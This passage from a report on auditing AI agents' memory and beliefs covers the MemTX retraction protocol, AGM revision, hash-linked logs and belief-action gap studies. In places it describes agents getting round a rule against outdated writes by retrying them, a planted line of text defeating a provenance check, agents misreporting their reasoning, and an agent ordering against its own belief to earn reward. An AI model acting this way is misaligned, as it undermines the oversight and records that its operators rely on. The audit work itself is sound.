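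The arithmetic is much less useful when the system treats every message as equally reliable. On part of LoCoMo, keeping only the latest value gave about equally accurate answers. In a synthetic test with contradictory statements of varying reliability, Nous identified the current value every time, while keeping the latest value worked 67% of the time. But this version estimated reliability from the wording, and it gave confidently phrased falsehoods a reliability of 0.96.

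Nous can also limit a message's reliability according to the channel it came through. If the limit for the salesman's emails were 0.2, the formula would divide the remaining 0.8 between the other two values, and the message would lower the probability of "valid" from 0.08 to about 0.04. This explains why 50 false messages from a distrusted channel failed to overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones. But it is questionable to treat an unreliable source's claim as evidence of the opposite when it should just count for little. When true corrections came through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

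A false claim can also avoid the limit by passing through a tool that the system trusts. Preventing this requires tracking where each claim originally came from, and Nous does not yet have software that does this.

### Retracting a belief and what followed from it

Suppose the agent looks up Norden in the registry and mistakenly gets the entry for Nordan, a different firm with a valid certificate. It stores "Norden's certificate is valid", adds Norden to a summary of approved suppliers and orders 200 valves. A week later somebody notices the mistake. Correcting only the stored belief would leave the summary wrong, and a log of changes to that belief would not show the inspector the summary or the order.

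The MemTX protocol can find both, because it links each record to those derived from it. A record moves through five stages:

1. Raw: an observation that nobody has yet proposed as a belief.
2. Tentative: the agent has proposed it, but other agents don't normally see it.
3. Validated: it has passed the checks.
4. Committed: the system treats it as a settled belief.
5. Action-safe: it has also passed through a transaction declared in advance to have effects outside the system.

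Before committing a record, the software checks four things. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is at least 0.9. The record must be within its period of validity. None of the records it derives from may be awaiting retraction. Finally, the record must not lose a conflict with another record. An outdated write always loses. Otherwise, the source with more authority wins, and if both have equal authority, the new record is quarantined until a user reviews it.

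The software also blocks irreversible actions, such as a refund, while a newly proposed record is still tentative. In its strictest mode, it requires at least one action-safe record as well. But that record can be about anything, even office opening hours, so meeting this requirement doesn't show that the action was based on a checked belief.

When somebody retracts a record, MemTX follows the links to everything derived from it and acts according to type:

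| What derives from the retracted record | What MemTX does | In the Norden example |
|---|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it | "Norden can supply the May order" no longer counts |
| A summary, profile or shared copy | Quarantines it until the system can rebuild it | The list of approved suppliers goes out of use |
| An action the agent can reverse | Logs that someone must compensate for it | The firm cancels the order |
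| An action it can't reverse | Logs it as a leaked effect | The valves are already installed |

Li and colleagues used a program to enumerate 5.5 million states of a small version of the protocol, and no committed belief depended on a revoked one in any of them. An earlier run had shown that the software missed some derived records on one path, and they then fixed this error.

The repair follows only the links that the system has recorded. In one set of hard test cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method that Li and colleagues tested, including MemTX, failed all of these cases. The agent could omit the source when it copied the text, leaving the software no link to follow. A missing link therefore doesn't show that two records are independent, so an inspector should search the rest of the store for the retracted claim.

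Agents could also get around the rule against outdated writes by retrying them. The software rejected the first attempt, but the retry began a new transaction in which the write no longer counted as outdated.

### Rules for rational change

MemTX's designers chose its rules, but logicians have also asked which rules any rational change of belief should follow. The best-known answer is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) calls it the first widely accepted formal account of belief change. In AGM, expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it. The theory's central idea, minimal change, is that someone who learns something new should give up no more beliefs than they have to.

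*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) compares an agent memory called Kumiho with these rules. Kumiho never overwrites a record. When a belief changes, it writes a new version, links it to the version it replaces and moves a tag called "current" to the new one. The old version no longer appears in the agent's searches, but an operator can still retrieve it. Kumiho also logs each time the tag moves, so an inspector can look up which version was current on a given date. Other links show which records depend on the belief, so that someone can reconsider them.

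The theory states its rules as postulates. In this table, A and B are beliefs:

| Postulate | What it requires | Status in Kumiho |
|---|---|---|
| Success | After revision by A, the agent believes A | Proved |
| Inclusion | Revision adds nothing except A | Proved |
| Vacuity | If A conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing | Proved |
| Consistency | If A doesn't contradict itself, neither does the result | Proved for single entries that are logically independent |
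| Extensionality | Equivalent statements of A have the same effect | Proved for the stored entries |
| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Revising by "A and B" gives the same result as revising by A and then adding B, if B fits | Open |
| Relevance and core-retainment | Removing A removes only beliefs that help to imply A | Park offers proofs, which work if each record holds one belief |
| Recovery | Removing A and adding it again restores everything | Rejected |

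Relevance and core-retainment come from Sven Ove Hansson's version of the theory for finite collections of beliefs, which suits a database better than the original. The original requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which is more than any database could hold.

The proofs of these two postulates have a gap. If one record contains both "Norden's certificate has lapsed" and "Norden delivers within five days", removing the first claim also removes the second, because the whole record is taken out of use. Yet the delivery time plays no part in implying that the certificate has lapsed. Park concedes this in the proof and justifies the removal by noting that the two claims were stored together, which does not meet the postulates' requirements. A firm can avoid the problem by storing one belief per record, which Kumiho supports.

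The consistency result is also limited because the proof treats different entries as logically independent. "Norden certificate: lapsed" and "Norden status: holds a valid certificate" could both be current at once without a formal contradiction. The language model that turns sentences into entries has to identify that they concern the same fact, and Park excludes that step from the guarantees. All 49 of his automated tests passed, but they check whether the software follows the formal rules, not whether the entries capture what people wrote.

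To settle the open postulates, Park would need to rank beliefs by how reluctantly the agent should give them up. He considers ranking them by age, by how many other records depend on them and by confidence, but finds problems with each. The choice would matter in a dispute over Norden, because ranking recent beliefs higher could favour the salesman's latest email, while ranking well-supported ones higher could favour the registry.

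Kumiho deliberately violates recovery. If the agent removes a belief and later learns it again, the system stores it as a new version and doesn't restore whatever accompanied the old one. An operator can return to the earlier state by moving the tag back, and the log records that move. This is better for an audit than automatic recovery because someone is responsible for the decision to restore the earlier state.

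Full compliance with AGM would not show that a belief was justified. The success postulate requires the agent to accept whatever information it revises by, so a store could comply with AGM while changing its belief about the certificate each time the salesman sent an email. *From Doyle to AGM* lists this unconditional acceptance of new information as one of the theory's assumptions. It also notes that the original postulates don't constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones, which can make a long series of changes unstable.

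### Hash-linked logs

A history of changes is useful only if nobody has edited it. Suppose an employee who approved the order from Norden later changes the log so that the ban appears to have ended in April. A hash-linked log would expose this edit. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short, fixed-length code, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry in the log contains a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash:

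hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If the employee edits entry 212, its content no longer matches its stored hash. If they recalculate that hash, the new one won't match the one that went into entry 213, and so on to the end of the log. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a program that recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

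Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, though. As *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out, only a copy of a hash kept somewhere else can reveal this. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten different positions:

| Protection | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
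|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 0% |
| Both, with an outside anchor | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to reveal them. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a batch of entries, here 100, in pairs until one hash remains, which covers the whole batch. A fork is a second, internally consistent version of the history shown to a different inspector. Detecting a fork requires an anchor, a hash published where the firm can't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. They consider a hash chain sufficient for an internal audit if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. An outside anchor is more justified in a refund dispute between the purchasing firm and Halden, since each side may distrust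 the other's servers.

These methods prove that an entry has not changed since the firm recorded it, but not that it was true. If the agent confused Norden with Nordan on 3 March, the mistaken entry will still pass verification. The methods also do not prove that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry and breaks no hash. An attacker who controls the computer that writes the log can add false entries with correct hashes, so anchoring protects only the entries anchored before the attacker took control.

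Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the code around the model write the log entries, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The entries should be kept where the agent can't edit them. When the agent saves a memory, the entry should identify the source passages, their hashes and level of trust, the writer, and the result of any check. When it merges memories, the entry should also list the ones it replaced or withdrew. Ordinary code can verify most of these links. Shah and Kathrotia leave open how to check whether a memory is true, except where an independent test can settle it, such as running a piece of code to see whether it fails.

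Source information must come from the system, not from the text. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

A permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. aiAuthZ keeps the encrypted contents separate from the hashes, so a firm can erase the contents and still verify the chain. The inspector can then confirm that a decision was made and what its outcome was, but can no longer read the contents.

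### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article does not require cryptographic protection against tampering, so an ordinary log could satisfy it.

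The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone group includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It would probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys valves for a factory.

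Article 12 refers to events and does not mention memories or beliefs. A change to a stored belief could still count as an event if it helps to explain a risk. For example, an agent that screens applicants might store "candidates from this college rarely stay" and then reject applicants from that college. But the article doesn't require providers to log every change to an agent's memory, keep earlier versions or link a belief to its evidence, so a provider could log each rejection without logging the belief behind it.

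## Do agents' actions agree with the beliefs attributed to them?

An inspector has to attribute beliefs to the purchasing agent before judging whether the order of 28 April agreed with them. These beliefs can come from an external record, the agent's own report, or a probe of its activations. Suppose the record puts the probability that Norden's certificate has lapsed at 80%, the agent says 70% when asked, and a probe indicates 50%. The same order can be consistent with one of these figures and inconsistent with another.

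Belief-action consistency, taken as a simple count of matching actions, treats a near tie and a gross blunder alike. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, instead measure how much value a choice gives up. If V(a, s) is the value of action a when the true state is s, and E averages over the states in proportion to their probability under the belief, then

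R = max E[V(a′, s)] − E[V(a, s)]

I = E[max V(a′, s)] − max E[V(a′, s)]

where a is the action the agent took and each maximum runs over all the actions a′ it could have taken. R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action under the belief. I is the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose ordering from Norden is worth −2 to the firm if the certificate has lapsed and 3 if it is valid, while waiting is worth 0 in both cases. With the record's 80%, the values are:

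| Choice | Lapsed (80%) | Valid (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | −2 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look up the certificate, then choose | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

If the agent orders, R = 0 − (−1.0) = 1.0 and I = 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The sum, 1.6, is how much worse ordering does on average than a fully informed agent would. If the agent waits, R is 0 but I is still 0.6, because it would still gain by looking up the certificate.

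Ordering is the better choice when the probability of a lapse is below 60%. The agent reported a probability of 70%, which would make its order a mistake with an R of 0.5. The probe gave 50%, which would make the order the right decision, with an R of 0.

### An external record in the game of Werewolf

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues compared an external record with what agents did in 1,080 games of Werewolf. Three of the nine players are werewolves, who know one another's identities and choose a victim every night. The other six form the good side, which includes a seer, who can secretly check one player a night, and a witch, who can save or poison someone. During the day, all the players talk and vote on whom to expel. Every player ran on deepseek-chat.

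For each player, software outside the model kept probabilities for every other player's role. It updated them after claims, votes and deaths, using only what that player was allowed to know. Each event changed the log-odds of a role by the product of three numbers: how much weight that type of event carries, whether it counts for or against the role, and how credible its source is.

The players saw a summary of these beliefs, such as their top suspects, in 200 games but not in another 200 with the same random seeds. The good side won 39.0% of games with the summary and 20.5% without it, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Yet the players' actions matched the record's top suspect only about 21% of the time.

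Gao and colleagues decline to credit the content of the beliefs for the extra wins. One reason is what happened when only one side saw them:

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Good-side wins | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 21% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9% |

The good side won more often when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when it saw them itself. The opposite should have happened if the beliefs worked by helping players identify the werewolves, because the werewolves already know who they are. The difference could be due to chance, since it is small compared with the margins of error, about seven percentage points for each condition. It could also mean that the extra text changed how the werewolves talked and voted in ways that hurt them.

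The comparison games are another reason for caution. Their prompts kept the section designed for beliefs but left out the beliefs, so these agents may have played worse than agents whose prompts never had that section. Gao and colleagues propose a test with a shuffled record that would help settle this, but they have not run it. Players would see the same section with the probabilities attached to the wrong people. If the good side still won 39% of its games, the content of the beliefs could not be the cause of that win rate.

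The 21% figure counts only exact agreement with the top suspect, although a player who votes for the second suspect or speaks more cautiously may also have used the record. It also combines both sides, which have opposite aims. A werewolf's top suspect is usually one of its teammates, whom it has reason to protect, which probably explains the 9% in the last row of the table. When only the good side saw the record, 37% of actions matched it. A player picking at random from eight others would match it about 12% of the time, or more often later in the game, when fewer players are left.

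The witch's use of poison shows how counting matches between actions and recorded beliefs can miss a useful change. Without the beliefs, witches used poison in 29 of 200 games and hit a member of their own side 22 times. With the beliefs, they used it in 11 games and hit their own side four times. They poisoned seven werewolves in each condition, so the whole improvement came from restraint. The count misses this because a witch who poisons nobody has no target to compare with the record. These numbers are small, but poisoning is irreversible, so restraint matters a lot.

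Since the players seemed to ignore useful advice, Gao and colleagues tried a prompt that pressed them harder to act on the top suspect. Over 80 games with each prompt, the share of matching actions rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%. These are too few games to prove that following the advice does harm, but the new prompt showed no benefit, so they rejected it.

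The likely explanation is that the probabilities in the record were often too close to single out one player. In the games where only the good side saw the record, its suspicion scores for real werewolves were on average just four percentage points higher than those for innocent players. If three players have probabilities of 31%, 30% and 29%, requiring the agent to vote for the first treats a near tie as a firm conclusion. R would be close to zero whichever of the three the agent chose, but a simple count would record a mismatch if it chose the second or third. Gao and colleagues therefore want the record to constrain the agent more strongly when its probabilities are more decisive. A firm could likewise block an order automatically when the probability of a lapse is 95% and refer it to the compliance manager when the probability is 55%.

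### The agent's own report

An auditor can ask an agent what it believes without a belief store or access to the model's activations. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers predict how they act in the Trust Game. In this game, one player has 10 dollars and chooses how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all released in 2024, played the first player in the role of invented people with specified traits such as age, education and personality.

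Before the game, the researchers asked each model how such traits affect people's behaviour, for example by having it rank age groups by how trusting they are. The model then played 50 characters, and the researchers ranked the same groups by how much money they had sent. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the median over nine traits:

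| What the researchers asked for | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking by trust, with no mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| A ranking by trust, after the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| An estimate of the dollars sent | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The result depended heavily on the wording of the question. Llama 3.1 70B's ranking of age groups was the exact reverse of its play when the question didn't mention the game, but matched it exactly when the question asked for dollars. However, the question about dollars led the models to exaggerate how much a trait matters. For openness to experience, the share of the variation in payments that they attributed to the trait differed from the true share by more than 50 percentage points.

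Some of the scatter is noise. Dividing fifty characters among several age groups leaves only a few in each, and a trait with two groups, such as US citizenship, can only score 1 or −1.

Repeating the Llama models' stated beliefs in their prompts raised the correlation between those beliefs and the models' play from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller. For Gemma, the correlation fell from 0.40 to zero. When Mannekote and colleagues replaced the stated beliefs with altered versions, all three models followed the new ones poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.40. They also had the models forecast their own payments over six rounds, and in most set-ups the forecasts were less accurate for later rounds. If the purchasing agent is like these models, its answer to "Would you order from a supplier without a certificate?" is better evidence about its next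 order than about one in three months.

The models in this experiment are old, and their beliefs about what kinds of people send money are quite different from a belief about a certificate. A newer test, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), is much closer to the purchasing agent's situation. It puts agents in charge of restocking an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, appear only through noisy signs like longer waiting times. The agent has to write a rationale with every order, so each order comes with a stated belief.

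The researchers scored costs on a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores all the warning signs, and 1 is the cost of a reference program that gets the same data as the agent and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The program is also given the simulation's true probabilities, which the agent doesn't have, but it can't observe the hidden problems directly.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay | Skill score |
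|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 |

All four models understood the situation about equally well, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that doesn't take the situation into account. The models made errors of both underreaction and overreaction. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but ordered nothing while its shelves were empty, because it was counting on 104 units in transit that the blockage was delaying. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks, and responded by fixing its freight rates for four weeks, flying in goods and ordering 80 more units when it was selling about 20 a week.

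Self-reports match behaviour better in studies of single decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models deciding whether to accept contracts made roughly rational choices given their own stated chances of success, with some aversion to risk. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, then among patients given a 30% chance of illness, those the model chooses to treat should turn out to be ill no more often than those it doesn't. In four medical settings, the decisions revealed information about illness that the stated probabilities had left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a degree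 of belief inferred from some of a capable model's answers helps predict its decisions.

These results may differ because one belief determines what the agent should do more fully than the other. With the payoffs given above, a 70% probability that the certificate has lapsed implies "wait", but "the port is congested" doesn't tell the agent how much to order, when or by which route. In the second case, an agent can fail because it plans badly, without contradicting its belief.

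### A probe of the agent's activations

Okcu and colleagues studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step but not its earlier moves. Probes on its activations estimated where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To compute R and I, the researchers also needed to know how much the agent valued each position. They inferred this by finding the values that would make its moves most likely.

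They did all this twice, once for a move that the model had to choose immediately and once for the move it chose after written reasoning:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves agreed better with the belief the probes decoded, but that belief became less precise. On states absent from its training, the location probe was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The improved agreement therefore did not come from a more precise belief about location. The values before and after reasoning come from separately fitted models and may not share a scale, so proportions are safer to compare than raw numbers. R accounted for 69% of the total before reasoning and 46% after.

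These figures depend on the probes and the inferred values as well as on the agent. The agent could see the whole grid, so it had little reason to be uncertain about its position. When the researchers asked it directly about the walls around it in 15 situations, every answer was correct, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Part of I may therefore come from errors in the probes. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. If the values are wrong, a consistent agent can look inconsistent, so some of the fall in R may be due to the inferred values fitting the agent better after reasoning.

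To find out when the agent made up its mind, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to choose a move. They define "commitment" as the point after which its preferred move no longer changed, so the word here means a settled preference, not a promise. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the agent stated a final choice in the text, and in all but one of them its preference had settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens. An inspector who reads the agent's reasoning about Norden should therefore expect much of it to come after the decision.

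When the model changed its preferred move, it rarely corrected its beliefs. At many points in the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it about the nearby walls, the key and the door. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. In 66 of 161 switches from a good move to a worse one, all the answers stayed correct. Three times, the model had chosen to walk into a wall but correctly reported that the direction was blocked.

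Okcu and colleagues then tested what controls the choice. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in that situation. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning. Adding a single sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct always changed the preferred move when the eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10% of cases.

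Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a place in the network where they could predict quite well how decided the model was. Pushing the activations there in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, and the result doesn't show that the model ignores this information. But information that a probe can read may not control the action. If the firm wants to explain an order later, it has good reason to save the reasoning text, which has been shown to affect the choice even where it doesn't describe that choice faithfully.

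Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did not have to infer the models' values in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, because the prompts stated the games' payoffs. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Probes estimated that strategy from the models' activations. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama covered only 34% of the distance from random to ideal play. The beliefs the models stated in words showed the same pattern, so the probes alone don't explain the gap between beliefs and actions. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

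### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose the inspector trusts the record's 80% and calculates an R of 1.0 for the order. Gao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of departure from a recorded belief: harmful mistakes, justified overrides and strategic moves. They propose these as concepts and have not yet used them to classify their games. The measurement could also be wrong, in which case there may have been no real departure.

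The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested favoured whichever action was labelled A, even when their decoded beliefs clearly supported B. Writing the belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not remove it. If the purchasing agent's form listed Norden as supplier A, that label alone might have led the agent to choose Norden.

In a justified override, the agent has information that the record lacks. For example, it may have checked the certificate registry that morning and seen a renewal that nobody had stored. The inspector should look for this information in what the agent received before it placed the order, because the agent could invent a good reason afterwards. Even if the valves turn out to be safe, that isn't enough to justify the override, since the agent may just have been lucky.

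In a strategic move, an agent deliberately acts against its belief. In Werewolf, a werewolf may vote against a teammate to look innocent. The purchasing agent might believe that the certificate has lapsed but order anyway because, under its instructions, it is rewarded for keeping the shelves full. This is more worrying for the firm than a mistake, since the agent would still place the order if it had better evidence about the certificate.

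Measurements are often wrong because the inspector assumes the wrong values. If waiting costs the firm 1.5 because production would stop, ordering, at −1.0, is the better choice even with an 80% chance of a lapse, and R drops from 1.0 to 0. The agent may also have its own preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting those the user had specified. An inspector who calculates R with the firm's values would then mistake a disagreement about aims for a failure to act on a belief.

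A belief can also change between the question and the decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked models for a probability based on the evidence alone. They then presented the same evidence with a penalty for each kind of mistake, and asked for both a probability and a decision. In one case, the penalty is 100 for offering a student unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. The model should therefore offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. This procedure shows whether a model changes its probability when only the penalties have changed, and, separately, whether its decision follows from the probability it gives at the same time. Small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, made both errors, and training on correct examples made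 them substantially more coherent. The inspector should likewise ask the purchasing agent about the certificate both with and without the details of the order.

Rates of mismatch between an agent's actions and beliefs can be misleading even when each belief is correct. In STOCKTAKE, Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the troubled weeks that it had diagnosed correctly but in only 19% of those it had missed. The other three models showed the same pattern. Deb and Krishnan explain that severe problems are easier to notice and harder to get through without a shortage. A firm that counted every shortage after a correct diagnosis as a mismatch would rate an agent less consistent merely because it had faced worse weeks.

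The inspector can often tell these explanations apart by restoring copies of the agent to the moment before the order. Besides editing the stored ban itself, they can change one other thing at a time:

| Suspected explanation | Change in the copy | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake caused by the form | Swap the letters of the two suppliers | The order follows the letter |
| A justified override | Remove the registry entry that the agent had read | The agent waits |
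| A strategic move | Remove the reward for full shelves | The agent waits |
| Wrongly assumed values | State that waiting costs nothing | The agent waits |

The last two changes can produce the same result, because an agent rewarded for full shelves loses out by waiting. The inspector then has to find out whether waiting would have hurt the firm or only the agent's score. The order served the firm's interests if waiting would have stopped production, but not if only the agent's score would have suffered. Models that suspect a test may also behave differently during it, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns, although *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as usual.

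## Does changing a stored belief change what the agent does?

The purchasing agent may avoid Norden for reasons other than the ban in its store. The model may have learned in training that firms don't buy safety valves from suppliers without a certificate, or the firm's standing instructions in the prompt may forbid such purchases. In either case, the agent would keep avoiding Norden after someone deleted the ban.

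To find out whether a stored belief affects an agent's actions, an inspector has to change the belief, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent acts differently. This test measures the agent's faithfulness to memory.

Logs of past behaviour often can't replace such a test. According to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), if a system retrieves the same number of memories every time, the outcomes don't determine how much any one memory contributed. Suppose the agent always retrieves five memories, and its success rate is a starting level plus a contribution from each memory. If every contribution were two points higher and the starting level ten points lower, the predictions for every logged task would be the same. We therefore can't tell from the log whether the memories, as a group, are helpful or useless.

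### Edited histories and edited lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, edited the memories of agents that learn from earlier tasks. These memories came in two forms. A raw history lists each action the agent took in an earlier task and what it observed afterwards. A condensed lesson is a sentence or two of advice drawn from such histories, for example to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict. The study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covered 13 models, nine test environments and four agent frameworks:

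| Framework | What the agent gets from earlier tasks | Test environments |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Histories and lessons collected beforehand | Questions that need several searches, simulated housework, online shopping |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Earlier solutions and a sheet of tips that it keeps updating | Two sets of mathematics problems, two of science and engineering questions |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons only | Errands on simulated websites |
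| G-Memory | Histories and lessons that a team of agents shares | Fact-checking, simulated housework |

The researchers changed either the histories or the lessons and left the rest of the prompt alone:

| Edit | What the agent sees | Edited material |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The usual heading with nothing under it | Histories, lessons |
| Shuffled | The original steps in random order | Histories |
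| Irrelevant | Material from an unrelated task, or a remark such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" | Histories, lessons |
| Corrupted | The original advice with error markers in place of some words | Lessons |
| Filler | Strings of symbols | Lessons |

Edits to the histories usually did a lot of damage, and edits to the lessons usually did little. These are some of the success rates:

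| Framework and model | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, housework | Irrelevant histories in place of the curated ones | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, housework | The team's own histories emptied | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, housework | Symbols in place of the lessons | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2, housework | The team's own histories shuffled | 75.4% | 47.0% |
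| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6, search questions | Various edits to the lessons | 53% | 47–56% |

With all the lessons replaced by symbols, the Qwen3 team completed one fewer of the 134 housework tasks. The search test had only 100 questions, and chance alone could move a score by six points, so its result rules out a large effect of the lessons but not a small one.

ReasoningBank has no histories that could overshadow the lessons. Removing the whole lesson section lowered success on all four groups of websites, but replacing the real lessons with corrupted lessons, irrelevant ones or even strings of symbols worked about as well as keeping them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agents benefited from superficial features, such as having a block of text in that place, rather than from what the text meant.

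Larger models were no more faithful to their lessons. Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, success rose with size, but the difference between histories and lessons remained. Each model wrote its own lessons in this test, so the larger models should have had better ones to follow. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, though stronger models have appeared since.

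The edits are imperfect tests of faithfulness. In the printed example of a corrupted lesson, the advice to look up the exact name is still easy to understand, so an agent that acted as if the lesson were intact could have been reading it correctly. An irrelevant history can also mislead an agent that would have succeeded without any history, which may explain part of the fall from 78.4% to 47.8%. The researchers measured success rather than the steps the agent took, so they could have missed edits that changed how an agent completed the task.

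### Three proposed causes

The first cause Zhao and colleagues propose is that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. A stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, the agent opened the right order and found the correct total, $365.42.

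The second is a bias in how the model processes its prompt. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the prompt from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Lessons scored low throughout the network, histories scored moderately, and the agent's progress on the current task had by far the most influence in the later layers. However, they measured influence only at the point right before the agent's final action, so they might have missed a lesson's effect on an earlier step.

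Third, the model often doesn't need the memory. On one set of 100 questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 after each of seven edits to the histories or lessons.

The refund case shows that agents sometimes follow their lessons. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. One stored rule, for instance, was that a task was finished once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the history the rule came from contradicted it.

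An average success rate can hide a stored lesson's effects. If a lesson makes the agent succeed at five tasks and fail at five others, replacing it with symbols leaves the average unchanged, even though the lesson decided the outcome of all ten. An inspector should therefore compare results task by task.

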